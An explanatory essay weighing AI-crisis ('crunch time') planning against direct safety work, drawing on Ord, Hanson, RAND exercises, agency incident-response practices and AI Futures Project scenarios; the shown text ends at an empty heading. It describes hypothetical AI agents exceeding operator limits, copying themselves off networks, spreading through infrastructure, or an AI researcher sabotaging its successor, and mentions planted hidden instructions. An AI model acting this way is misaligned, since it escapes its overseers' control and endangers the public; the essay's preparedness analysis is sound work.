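# Planning for an AI crisis or doing AI safety work now: how the two uses of time compare

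## What is being compared: planning for crunch time and work done now

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. Some people in the field expect, or at least take seriously, a short period in which governments, AI companies and researchers make many of the decisions that determine how advanced AI turns out. They call this period crunch time. Nobody can be sure it will come, but anyone who has to act in it will have little time to think. People who work in the field now can spend an hour on crunch-time planning, which means working out beforehand what to do in that period, or on direct work, which means alignment research, governance work and field-building done for the results they produce today.

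By October 2026 planning had moved from forum posts into large institutions. In *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, Townsend (2026) reported ten voluntary practices from three US agencies for incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, exceed their operators' limits. Tom's Hardware relayed reports in *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers are building contingency plans for a runaway AI. If those reports are right, staff at these companies have to decide now how much time such plans deserve.

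### Where the idea of crunch time comes from

Eli Tyre (2021) set out the problem in *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, a forum post he labelled a brainstorm. He started from a claim he sometimes heard about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. According to this claim, researchers cannot tell which alignment work will matter while transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) is still far off, but later they will have powerful systems similar to the ones they need to align and will learn quickly from each attempt. Most alignment work would therefore happen in the last few years, or perhaps the last few months. Tyre did not argue for the claim, but asked what would follow if it were true. He answered that researchers in 2021 should mostly be equipping whoever would be working in that final period. People still make the claim,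 and others still doubt it. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* records both the reasoning behind it and the suspicion that it reflects the speaker's lack of ideas.

Most of Tyre's suggestions are about preparing people rather than planning for events. Tyre suggests that researchers learn machine learning, and perhaps computer security, before they need it, find out how much rest makes them most productive, practise taking up new AI tools quickly, and prepare for the psychological strain. Readers raised planning for events in their replies. One recalled that staff at AI Impacts, a research group, had discussed but never run "fire drills", in which they would spend a day or a week pretending that, for example, DeepMind had just announced a system that passes the Turing test and would demonstrate it a week later. Another asked who would declare crunch time and on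 what grounds, and feared that people who had not settled this beforehand would lose far too much of the available time arguing about it.

Tyre wrote "final crunch time" because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already used "crunch time" for the whole present era. To Tyre's regret, readers dropped the "final", and "crunch time" now usually means the final period.

*Slowing AI*, a brief post, lists several reasons why an hour of work should be worth more during crunch time than now. By then, stronger models speed up safety research, researchers can see more clearly what the critical systems will look like, and governments and companies pay more attention. But more people are also trying to influence events, which may leave less for any one of them to add. The post concludes that crunch time is roughly the more valuable period, though how much more is unclear even for a particular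 goal. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured the difference.

*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (Rose Hadshar, 2023) defines the idea more carefully. Of all the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out, some matter more than others, and some are easier to influence. How easy depends on who is trying. For example, a person two steps removed from the US president can influence decisions that a graduate student cannot. Nobody can influence a decision already taken, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The important decisions that can be influenced may cluster in time, and Hadshar calls such a cluster crunch time.

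There may be no single crunch time when the most important decisions cluster. Those decisions could already have been made. They could gradually become rarer as people lose power to AI systems, come in several clusters, or fall at different times for government officials and for staff at AI companies. Even if there is a single cluster, it could last a day or five years, and a plan for a day is of little use over five years.

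People could also live through crunch time without recognising it. Hadshar contrasts a world in which someone's probability of being in crunch time jumps from 5% to 65% with one in which it hovers at 48% indefinitely. A plan set to start "when crunch time begins" would never start in the second world. Observers already disagree about whether crunch time has begun. *It's Crunch Time*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, includes the claim that it "is arguably here now", while Ruthenis writes in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, "I don't think we're in the crunch time." As of 2023, Hadshar had seen no work on which concrete signs would mark the start. Hadshar nonetheless favours scenario planning and keeping plans "in drawers", partly because the events they cover might also happen outside any cluster.

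### What planners produce

The products of planning differ a good deal in how much time they take and what they are for. A scenario is a detailed account of how events might unfold, written to expose problems and test proposals. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, spent most of its time for a year on *AI 2040*, published in 2026. In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six uncertain factors into five contrasting futures. It leaves out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can try their own policies against each future.

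A playbook is a document in which planners write down who does what if a stated event occurs. The newest example is the set of practices that Townsend reported, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 16 October 2026. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the ten practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies define the triggering event as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has imposed. If an attacker plants a hidden instruction and the agent obeys it, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. They also define a near-miss, in which such an event did not happen but was a foreseeable or imminent risk.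 The practices are voluntary and written for many organisations at once, so a company that adopted them would still have to decide who does each task.

A decision rule is a commitment, made beforehand, to act in a stated way when a stated condition holds. The same agencies advise organisations to carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and to start or resume only when leadership is satisfied. This is a soft rule, because leaders would have to judge under pressure whether they were satisfied. A harder rule would specify a measurement and a threshold. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that when senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced an invented AI crisis with no agreed threshold for calling it one, they spent time debating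 what they were facing instead of responding. The researchers ran no comparison session with an agreed threshold, so how much time a rule would have saved is a guess.

That session was a tabletop exercise, a rehearsal in which people play decision-makers in an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the format used at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Ten to sixteen people take part for two hours, with no preparation. In the scenario that the team ran four times with different players, participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee. They first had to advise the president on a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure.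 Researchers also had to spend time writing the scenario, taking notes and compiling the results.

Planners also draft legal texts. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaties and agreements on AI in advance, because leaders in a crisis have little time to negotiate from scratch.

### What direct work consists of

Alignment research is the technical branch of direct work. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes verification, which means assessing whether a system works as its developers specified, among its research priorities for technical AI safety. If a researcher finds a reliable way to do this, developers can use it on their current systems, whatever happens later.

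Governance work aims at laws, standards and institutions, including rules on incident reporting. According to *AI Security Policy*, by the non-profit The Future Society, three jurisdictions have adopted such rules for AI: California, New York and the EU. The Future Society adds that "reporting is not response", because no US federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. It has a stake in this point, since emergency preparedness is one of its two priorities, but the distinction is sound. A reporting law is useful every time a company files a report, whereas a response plan is useful mainly in an emergency.

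Field-building means recruiting, training and funding people so that more safety work gets done later. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, for example, offers free one-to-one advice. Field-building pays off slowly, which some in the field accept. An AI safety researcher replying to the forum question *Is it crunch time yet?* preferred "significantly better help in 5 or 10 years" to weak help immediately.

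Planning and direct work overlap. Incident response, for example, is also a research topic, and is one of thirteen topic headings in the main part of Singapore AISI's list. Much of what Tyre proposed, such as learning computer security early, looks like field-building with a deadline. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the work would still have been worth doing if crunch time never came. A skilled researcher would still be useful, but a list of phone numbers to call if an AI system escapes probably wouldn't be, unless someone needed it for a smaller incident.

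### A researcher with a free week

Suppose an alignment researcher has five free working days. She can write a playbook for her company on what to do if an agent copies itself outside the company's network, run an experiment on a tool that monitors agents, or train a new colleague. The opportunity cost of a day on the playbook is the value of the best alternative she gives up. If the experiment is worth more than the training, the opportunity cost is the value of a day's work on the experiment, and you don't add the value of the training.

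The marginal hour is one more hour added to what she is already spending, and its value changes as she goes on. On the first day of work on the playbook, she decides who may shut the system down and how to reach that person at night. By the fifth day, she is polishing instructions for events that will almost certainly never happen. Suppose five successive days on the playbook are worth 10, 6, 3, 2 and 1 units, and each day on the experiment is worth 4 (these numbers are invented).

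| Days on the playbook | Days on the experiment | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 26 |
| 2 | 3 | 28 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |

A full week of planning produces 22 units, and a full week of research produces 20. Yet she does best to switch to research after two days of planning, because a third day of planning would produce only 3 units, while a day of research would produce 4. Someone who compared only the weekly totals would plan all week and spend three days on planning that would have been better spent on research.

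Real work often can't be divided this smoothly. If the experiment yields nothing until she has given it all five days, a mixed week gives her only the value of her work on the playbook, and she is back to choosing between 22 and 20.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about crunch-time planning tend to mix three questions: whether planning is useful at all, whether the next hour of planning is more useful than the next hour of research, and who would be spending that hour. Evidence on one question may not answer the others.

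Saying that a plan is useful is a weak claim, because any benefit makes it true. Smith and colleagues report that their participants wanted a detailed response plan written before the crisis. This is some evidence that plans are useful, at least according to people who had just sat through an invented emergency. But the team set out to learn which issues, capabilities and playbooks mattered to participants, not what they would give up to get them.

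Whether the next hour should go to planning depends on how much planning people have already done. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on alignment and prevention but very little on what to do once an AI system operates outside human control. If so, planning may still be at the stage the playbook was at on its first day, when an hour adds the most. The lack of planning does not prove this, though, because people may neglect an activity because it achieves little. Some planning also takes much longer than an hour. The AI Futures Project, considering another big scenario in its announcement of *AI 2040*, said that "these megaprojects take so much time", and for such a group the next unit of planning may be another year.

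What people give up to plan for crunch time depends on what they would otherwise be doing. An official who spends two hours at a RAND exercise gives up other government business, while an alignment researcher gives up work that few others can do. The exercises may also compete with alignment research for money, since they drew partly on gifts from funders such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also fund that research. One reader who replied to Tyre described a group for whom alignment is not worth their time until crunch time begins, when it would become their main concern. People in that group could spend an afternoon now learning whom to call and what to offer without taking any time from alignment research.

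## The case that crisis planning is low-value speculation

Skeptics of crisis planning argue that the same time would produce more if spent on direct safety work, mainly because nobody can foresee a crisis clearly enough to plan for it in useful detail. They add that direct work also prepares people for a crisis and is useful even if none comes.

### Why the timing of work matters

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord examined how the value of an hour's work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe) depends on when someone does it. He described one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early.

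Ord calls the reason for waiting "nearsightedness", meaning that the further off something is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to influence it. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk was more serious, that she picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work without her, or that she should have worked on policy. She did nothing foolish, but she would have wasted less effort if she had waited until she knew more.

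Early work can still be worth more when it changes the direction of later work, which Ord calls course setting. Suppose a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. Every year that nobody notices adds another year of the wrong training, so an hour spent finding the mistake is worth more the earlier it comes.

Self-improvement is also more useful when it comes early. A student who takes a degree at the start of a career has more years to use it than one who takes it near the end. Ord counts political influence and better-run organisations as self-improvement, provided the gain lasts and needs little upkeep.

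An hour can also increase the amount of work people do later, which Ord calls growth. The simplest way is to earn money and invest it. At a return of a few per cent a year after inflation, the money buys about twice as much labour two or three decades later. Movement building, which means persuading people to give their own time to the cause, can grow faster because some recruits bring in others. Ord expects this growth to level off once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

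The last effect is serial depth. Some research has to start early because its stages must be done in order, just as builders must finish the structure of a skyscraper's first storey before starting the second. Ord is less sure of this effect than of the others, and the examples he knows from business suggest a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Ord puts rough numbers on two of these effects. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that an extra early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of work later. Both numbers are judgements, not measurements, and they are hard to combine. Multiplying them would make an hour of movement building worth a thousand hours of specific research done in the same year, but Ord says only that growth or a better course could plausibly produce ten times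 as much value. He also took most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, relying on a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate gave AI of roughly human level a 50% chance of existing by 2040, or by 2050 in a subgroup of leading AI researchers.

Sceptics can make a fairly strong case against playbooks by applying Ord's reasoning, although he did not write about them. Few kinds of work are as specific as a playbook. Whoever writes one has to guess what the AI system will do, which company will be running it and which officials will have authority over it, and a wrong guess on any of these can make the instructions useless. Other people may also do the work anyway. Someone who drafted instructions in 2024 for handling rogue AI agents would have seen three US agencies publish their own practices for such incidents by October 2026.

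Sceptics also argue that playbooks can wait because they take less time from start to finish than research does. Most of the useful work on a playbook may take only a day or two, as it did for the researcher with a free week, so a planner can leave it until the crisis is closer. But a team whose research takes three years of successive experiments has to start three years ahead. Sceptics who argue this assume that somebody will notice in time that the crisis is getting closer.

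### Hanson's argument for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, sees little point in planning how to control AI systems long before anyone knows in detail how they do the tasks where losing control would matter. He argues that people have usually needed such detail to control earlier systems, and that money invested now, rather than spent on analysis, will pay for far more analysis later. He compares an AI system escaping control to a coup, in which the managers of a firm or an army stop obeying its owners. Hanson thinks that societies' existing methods for dealing with coups, together with liability insurance, will mostly be enough.

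Hanson had made a similar case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019. He said people should normally wait until a problem appears in substantial form, unless they have a particular reason to think early effort has special leverage.

One reason to start work now would be that AI progress is lumpy, Hanson's word for progress that comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. Suppose powerful AI will arrive all at once, at an unpredictable time, after an average wait of 200 years. The chance that it arrives next year is then about 0.5%, which Hanson accepts would be high enough to justify starting immediately. If progress is smooth, however, AI might arrive 10% earlier or later than expected, and people will have time to see it coming. Hanson considers smooth progress much more likely. He points out that in every academic field the most-cited papers account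 for a fairly small share of all citations, and that engineers improved the best locomotives mostly by small steps.

Hanson argues that problems will mostly appear one by one, and that people will deal with each as it appears. If he is right, the important decisions may not cluster, in which case a plan written for a cluster of them will go unused.

But Hanson would postpone alignment research and field-building along with planning. When the interviewers from AI Impacts suggested that people could at least start building a field, he asked them to imagine people in the year 1000 building a field to study nuclear war or criminals' privacy rights. He said a field is worth building only just before somebody needs it. A researcher who cites Hanson against planning therefore has to explain why her own research shouldn't wait too.

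Hanson's argument is also weaker now than when he made it. In 2019 he expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, and in 2022 he wrote that people had only vague ideas of what AI would look like once it played a much larger role in the economy. Since then, developers have built the AI agents that the US agencies' practices cover, so someone who follows Hanson's rule of waiting for concrete systems can now plan for those agents' failures. His financial argument depends on a long wait, because at 3% a year money grows by only 9% in three years.

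One of Hanson's worries still applies to planners who publish alarming scenarios, though not to those who write playbooks for use inside a company. He fears that if many people warn publicly about AI before the danger is acute, the public will have learned to dismiss such warnings by the time they are justified.

### Research as practice for crunch time

Some alignment researchers prefer research to planning for a different reason. The models that worry them most do not exist yet, so they experiment on weaker ones, which they consider poor proxies. They hold a version of the claim that Tyre started from, and expect to do about 90% of the important work in a short window at the start of crunch time, after a company has trained its first model capable of catastrophe and before the company's staff begin using it. Researchers' hours will be very scarce in that window. The company may employ far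 fewer safety researchers than the whole field does today, and each day of delay could cost it something like a billion dollars in revenue. These researchers therefore think it is worth spending months now to save days, or even hours, then. The 90%, the billion dollars and the trade of months for days are all guesses.

Experiments on weak proxies can save time later even if nobody trusts their exact results. If one technique worked better than another on today's models, researchers will know which to try first. They will still have the software they wrote, along with general tools such as Inspect, for running evaluations, and TransformerLens, for studying a model's inner workings. They will also know who is good at which kind of work, such as studying models' internals or attacking safeguards.

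If this is right, researchers already prepare for crunch time when they do ordinary research. An hour on an experiment produces whatever value the experiment has today, plus some practice and some reusable tools, while an hour on a playbook mostly produces readiness for the events it covers. Planning is the better choice only if it produces enough extra readiness per hour to make up for the lost research results.

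Critics of the argument object that a poor experiment can be worse than none. A perfectly rational researcher would give a weak result little weight and lose nothing, but real people read too much into results. They may then enter crunch time with confident false beliefs, when they would have been safer knowing they were ignorant, and at worst they may overlook a fatal problem. Defenders accept this but reply that experienced researchers take only rough lessons from such experiments. They admit that junior researchers often take the numbers too seriously and mistake their seniors' warnings for routine modesty. The critics doubt experienced researchers too, because an experiment may not measure what its designers think it measures, in which case even the rough lesson is wrong and should be ignored. Both sides rely on their impressions of colleagues to judge how researchers read results.

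If the critics are right, the tools and tested people that come from safety work are still worth something. But planners can test people too, since a two-hour tabletop exercise shows who stays calm and who asks useful questions.

Researchers also disagree about how weak the proxies are. Some who share most of this view think the best present research is already worth as much per hour as research done in crunch time, so they don't need to justify it as practice.

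Defenders of the argument also do some crunch-time planning without calling it that. They advise researchers to start from a problem they would face in crunch time, work out what they don't understand about it, and then design an experiment that imitates it in a current model. The first two steps are close to writing a scenario. They warn against simply building the best argument that a current model is safe, because that argument will usually be that the model is too weak to do serious harm, and the methods behind it won't help with a stronger model. A researcher who never thinks about crunch time may therefore run experiments that don't prepare anyone for it.

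### Rules that lawmakers are writing now

Governance work can have a deadline. Someone with better wording can still change a rule while lawmakers are drafting it, but after it passes, changing it requires an amendment. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice already contain provisions for developers of the most advanced models. A crisis playbook can often wait until next month, but the vote on a draft law may be over by then.

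Lawmakers can also make companies prepare. A company that has to report incidents must decide who looks for them and who files the report. This does part of a crisis planner's work, but it doesn't settle how the company will respond to an incident.

The value of an hour of governance work is much harder to estimate. These rules exist, but many people advised the officials who wrote them, and the officials might have adopted similar wording without any one adviser. Stephen McAleese estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that about 500 people, including about 50 at the European AI Office, worked full-time on non-technical AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. With so few people, one more could well matter, but a headcount doesn't show whether those already there succeed.

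Governance work can also lose its value quickly. In early 2025, some people in the field argued that a few months of events, including the start of the second Trump presidency and the release of new models by OpenAI and DeepSeek, had made many existing governance strategies obsolete. If they were right, much of the work on those strategies lost its value in the way Ord describes, even though it dealt with the present.

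### What field-building yields

Asya gives an argument for field-building in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. You can do some direct work yourself, or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. If you succeed, you have nearly doubled your lifetime impact. The argument depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade equally talented people.

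Asya makes grants at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The team Asya works on gave over $150 million in 2025 to bring people into the field. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. For 60% of them, the top four influences they named without prompting included a programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours.

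These answers are good evidence that field-builders reach people who later do the work, but weaker evidence that field-builders caused them to do it. The team surveyed people who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so it did not count students who went to the same university groups and then chose other careers. The respondents also had to guess what they would have done otherwise. Asya admits having no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work, but suspects that many recent recruits at technical and policy organisations would achieve more by founding a field-building organisation or helping to set its strategy. This is an informed judgement from someone whose job is to fund such organisations.

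MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, advertises that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded organisations in the field. It has also published a more cautious analysis of a 2025 survey. Of the 123 alumni who answered, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 24 with giving them professional contacts. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on what the programme achieves.

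The same analysis suggests that an extra hour of field-building would probably do more good if spent finding mentors than attracting applicants. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 programme, so persuading one more person to apply adds little. Experience in another profession doesn't make entry easy. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience who called the switch the most complicated career move they had made.

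Ord guessed that an early hour of movement building yields a hundred later ones, which can be roughly checked against McAleese's figures for the field's growth. McAleese estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, and that its technical side grew by about 21% a year over the longer period from 2010. A field growing at 21% a year would have grown about tenfold in the 12 years since Ord wrote, and would need 24 years to grow a hundredfold. The headcounts are rough because McAleese built them partly from team pages and LinkedIn, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader suggested that he might be undercounting by 50 to 100%.

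Ord's guess was about the return on one extra hour, so growth of the whole field tests it only indirectly. Someone who joins because of a field-builder and works 1,800 hours a year for five years contributes 9,000 hours. The field-builder would match Ord's guess if recruiting that person took 90 hours, but would fall far short if it took 2,000. Neither the Coefficient Giving survey nor the MATS survey shows how many hours it takes to recruit someone who would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

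### Applying the same tests to research

The nearsightedness argument against planning also counts against much alignment research. Ord's guess that work done too early might be worth less than a tenth of later work was about specific research. He advised people to spend more of the following decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to do more of the research on specific risks in the decades after that. He allowed for some early research, mainly because it would show whether a risk was real, give the subject academic standing or help with recruitment.

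That decade ended in 2024, so by Ord's schedule specific research is more worthwhile now than when he wrote, and so are specific plans. How much more depends on how far off transformative AI is. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that work on current machine-learning methods is more likely to be relevant if transformative AI comes soon. Likewise, a playbook for next year's agents is more likely to name the right companies than one for agents in 2045.

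The table shows roughly how quickly these effects change. It assumes that specific work loses value at a constant rate, invented so that work done 30 years early keeps a tenth of its value. It also assumes that field labour grows at 21% a year, McAleese's rate for the technical side, and money at 3%.

| Years until crunch time | Value that specific work keeps | Growth of field labour | Growth of invested money |
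|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 46% | 6.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 22% | 45 times | 1.8 times |

If crunch time is 20 years away, specific planning and specific research both look poor, and field-building looks far better than either, though the field's growth might level off before then. If crunch time is three years away, nearsightedness reduces the value of both specific planning and specific research by only about a fifth, and the field's labour less than doubles.

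A researcher therefore can't choose between writing a playbook and running an experiment on the basis of nearsightedness alone. To favour the experiment, the sceptic has to show that plans lose their value faster than research does. This is often plausible, because a reliable method of verifying what a system does could work on many systems, while a playbook may be useful for only one kind of incident. But in almost any emergency, a company will need to know who has the authority to shut down a system, and the results of some experiments apply only to a kind of model that developers will soon abandon.

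Sceptics also ask planners for evidence that the sceptics themselves cannot supply for direct work. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to calculate the value of a career in safety research and found that nobody had measured how much the research reduces the risk. He had to assume that each doubling of the total research done cuts the risk by a fixed percentage. He later disowned some of his other numbers, but correcting them would not provide the missing measurement. If his assumption is right, an extra hour of research is worth about half as much once the field has done twice as much work, so successful field-building gradually reduces the value of each further hour.

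Direct safety work may even do harm. In reply to Hazem, Michael Dickens wrote that much past safety research had made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the hard part of working on AI was making sure the work had a positive effect at all. Neither offered measurements, but if Dickens is right about even some of this research, an hour spent on that part was worth less than an hour spent on a plan nobody used.

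Planners can also cite Ord, who ranks strategic thinking among the things to do early and describes his own essay as an example of course setting. Crunch-time planning counts as course setting if it changes what people work on. An alignment team might write a scenario, realise that one of its projects cannot finish in time and switch to another, and the sooner it does so the better. But if the team already knows what it will work on, another week spent polishing instructions for an unlikely emergency won't change its later work. By Ord's reasoning, the team should leave that week's work until it can see the emergency more clearly.

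## The case that crisis planning is cheap insurance

Supporters of crisis planning accept that nobody can foresee a crisis in detail. But they argue that anyone who waits until one is visible may have only weeks left, and that some things a company can do now will be much harder by then. The AI Futures Project made this case in a 2025 essay on the EU's Code of Practice. The essay advises "AGI companies", meaning those on course to be among the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). The group would most like these companies to work with each other and with governments to stop racing towards superintelligence. It recommends planning as a backup in case the race continues.

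### Weeks to decide

The group expects companies to face their hardest decisions during takeoff, when AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the leading American company has perhaps a few weeks to decide whether to give its computing power to an AI researcher that outperforms any human and that nobody at the company understands. If the system has aims of its own, it might sabotage the development of its far more capable successor. If it is safe, holding it back may needlessly give up America's lead over China and the alignment research the system could have done.

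Because both mistakes are serious, a company needs evidence about the system rather than a simple rule such as "if in doubt, wait". The group wants companies to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough and which risks they are willing to run. Suppose a company has six weeks. If its staff agreed a year earlier on which tests would settle the matter, they can spend all six weeks running them, rather than four weeks arguing about which tests to run and two running them.

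The six weeks are invented, and the group's "weeks" come from a scenario it wrote. A company with a year to decide would lose much less by starting from nothing. But RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also supports an early start. It says a common finding of RAND's research on advanced AI is that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

### Agreeing on rules before anyone knows who gains

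The philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. The AI Futures Project thinks powerful people in AI are still behind a similar veil, because they don't yet know which policies will benefit them at crunch time. The group therefore expects them to make plans now that are better for everyone than those they would make later.

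The argument is most convincing for agreements between rival companies. If one company gains a lead that the others can't close, the others could merge with it and help, or jointly press governments to step in. A reader raised this scenario in reply to *What's the short timeline plan?*, a 2025 post by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Each company has some reason to accept terms that are fair to both the leader and the rest while any of several might end up in front, but much less reason once it is clearly ahead.

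On other questions, the companies already know their interests. They all expect to want to sell their models, so they already have a reason to prefer loose release rules, even before crunch time.

A company may also fail to follow its own plan, even a fair one. The AI Futures Project points out that companies enforce their safety policies themselves, and it doubts that a company would pause a lucrative product because of a promise in "an obscure PDF" from five years earlier. Even Anthropic, which the group credits with taking its policy relatively seriously, had retreated by 2025 from one of its original commitments when that commitment became inconvenient. If a company publishes its plan early, outsiders can at least see what it later changes.

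### Who gets a say

For now, a company can show its plans to academics, lawmakers and outside testers. During takeoff, it may have no time to ask Congress or the public, and its security may be too tight for its engineers to discuss a safety plan with outside experts. The AI Futures Project fears that a few executives and a small group of government overseers would then decide alone how much risk of extinction is acceptable.

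Companies that consult early also learn whom to call. The group counts the Code's requirement for independent testing as a kind of emergency preparation because a company has to find competent testers and practise working with them. The group also argues that officials who have watched AI capabilities rise can hire and train people to oversee takeoff. It doesn't expect a competent response if the president first hears of the problem in a midnight phone call from a company asking for help.

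The group also wants companies to choose now who will make the hardest decisions. When AGI is close and a company's valuation is soaring, its chief executive and shareholders will have a strong financial reason not to pause, so someone with an incentive to reduce risk should have influence too. At a minimum, the company could appoint a safety officer it must consult before any risky deployment. The group would prefer something like "three lines of defense", a risk management scheme in which the people running a project manage its risks, a separate team checks their work, and internal auditors check both.

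Nearsightedness weakens this argument much less than it weakens the case for detailed playbooks, because a decision about who may halt a deployment applies whatever the AI system turns out to be. This decision takes a few meetings rather than months of work. Still, a chief executive who only has to consult the safety officer can deploy over the officer's objections. A board that wants the officer to have a real veto will find it easier to grant one now, when using it would cost the company relatively little.

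### What people learn by writing a plan down

In December 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their alignment plans, as OpenAI had just done. The challenge appeared in a forum post by their co-worker Rob Bensinger. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's plan, which was to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI, but they thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had made it public.

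Yudkowsky and Soares valued plans, even though they didn't expect events to follow them, because a company that writes one has to state its crucial assumptions in one place. Its staff can then notice when two assumptions conflict, and see what else has to change when new information arrives. They were happy with a plan that had branches if the company expected to settle an important uncertainty later.

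Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, not even a secret one. One reader would have been very surprised if the companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if their staff had no agreed view or clear document. If the reader was right, these companies could have learned a lot from a short exercise, because people who have already thought hard about a problem mostly need to find out where they disagree.

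Hobbhahn's own plan shows how writing a plan exposes its assumptions and conflicts. He thought AI might be able to replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027, and argued that if this was even about 10% likely, there should be a plan for it. He imagined a company that would carry out his plan but accept no more than three months' delay. He called his answer low-effort and pointed out an inconsistency in it. The plan relied on models that reason in language people can follow, which might be more expensive to run, but a company that refuses a longer delay might also refuse that expense. He thought a better plan would state where the risk comes from, how large it is, how much the company will spend on safety and how much risk it will accept.

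Readers soon found other gaps. Hobbhahn had assumed that governments would not react in time, so he left out work such as explaining the risks to senior officials and preparing them for emergencies. Several readers thought this was a serious omission. One complained that he had said little about how to align AI systems, as opposed to how to monitor and contain them. Another pointed out that his plan depended on the United States keeping its lead, but the security he asked for would not stop the most capable states if they made stealing a model a top priority.

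Hobbhahn had also written that a plan without certain essential parts would very likely end in catastrophe. A reader objected that some of these were backups for others, so omitting one would often do no harm. Hobbhahn agreed that he should have said only that the risk would be higher than humanity ought to accept. He had wanted this sort of criticism, and he thinks AI companies should publish detailed plans, leaving out anything secret, so that governments, academics and others can improve them.

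Hobbhahn said that writing the post had helped him decide what to prioritise. The AI Futures Project gives a more specific example in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), which describes its work on the scenario that became *AI 2040*. The writers wanted the United States and China in the scenario to agree to a pause before either had built an AI that was better at programming than any human. They then realised that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the scenario and changed their current policy priorities to match. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that such technology would take one to two years to get ready, so governments that noticed the gap only during a crisis would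 be too late to fill it.

Both examples are the writers' own accounts of their work, and neither includes a comparison with people who did not write a plan. Someone who asked "how would each side check?" might have found the gap in the US–China agreement in an hour. The examples are good evidence that people find problems when they have to be specific, but weak evidence that they need a year-long scenario to do it. The AI Futures Project considers even a one-page scenario better than nothing.

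### Preparation that isn't plan-writing

Much of what Hobbhahn recommends is work for engineers. He thinks some of the security a company will need when AI takes over its research may take several years to develop. It may not feel necessary yet, so only a company that plans far ahead will have it in time. He wants every AI company to have a full team building monitors for bad behaviour in its models. He also guesses that building tests for a safeguard takes at least as much work as inventing the safeguard.

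Most of this work would be worth doing even if crunch time never came. Better security also protects a company from ordinary thieves, and good monitors can catch failures in the models it already sells. RAND calls such investments "no regret". They are mostly direct work rather than planning, so an argument that companies should prepare heavily is not by itself an argument for writing more playbooks.

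People can still use a plan to decide which of these projects to start first. Suppose a team spends a week working out what it would need in a crisis and discovers that one security upgrade takes three years. That may be the team's most useful week of the year if the company then starts the upgrade, but if it doesn't, the team might as well have spent the week on research.

### How far the insurance comparison holds

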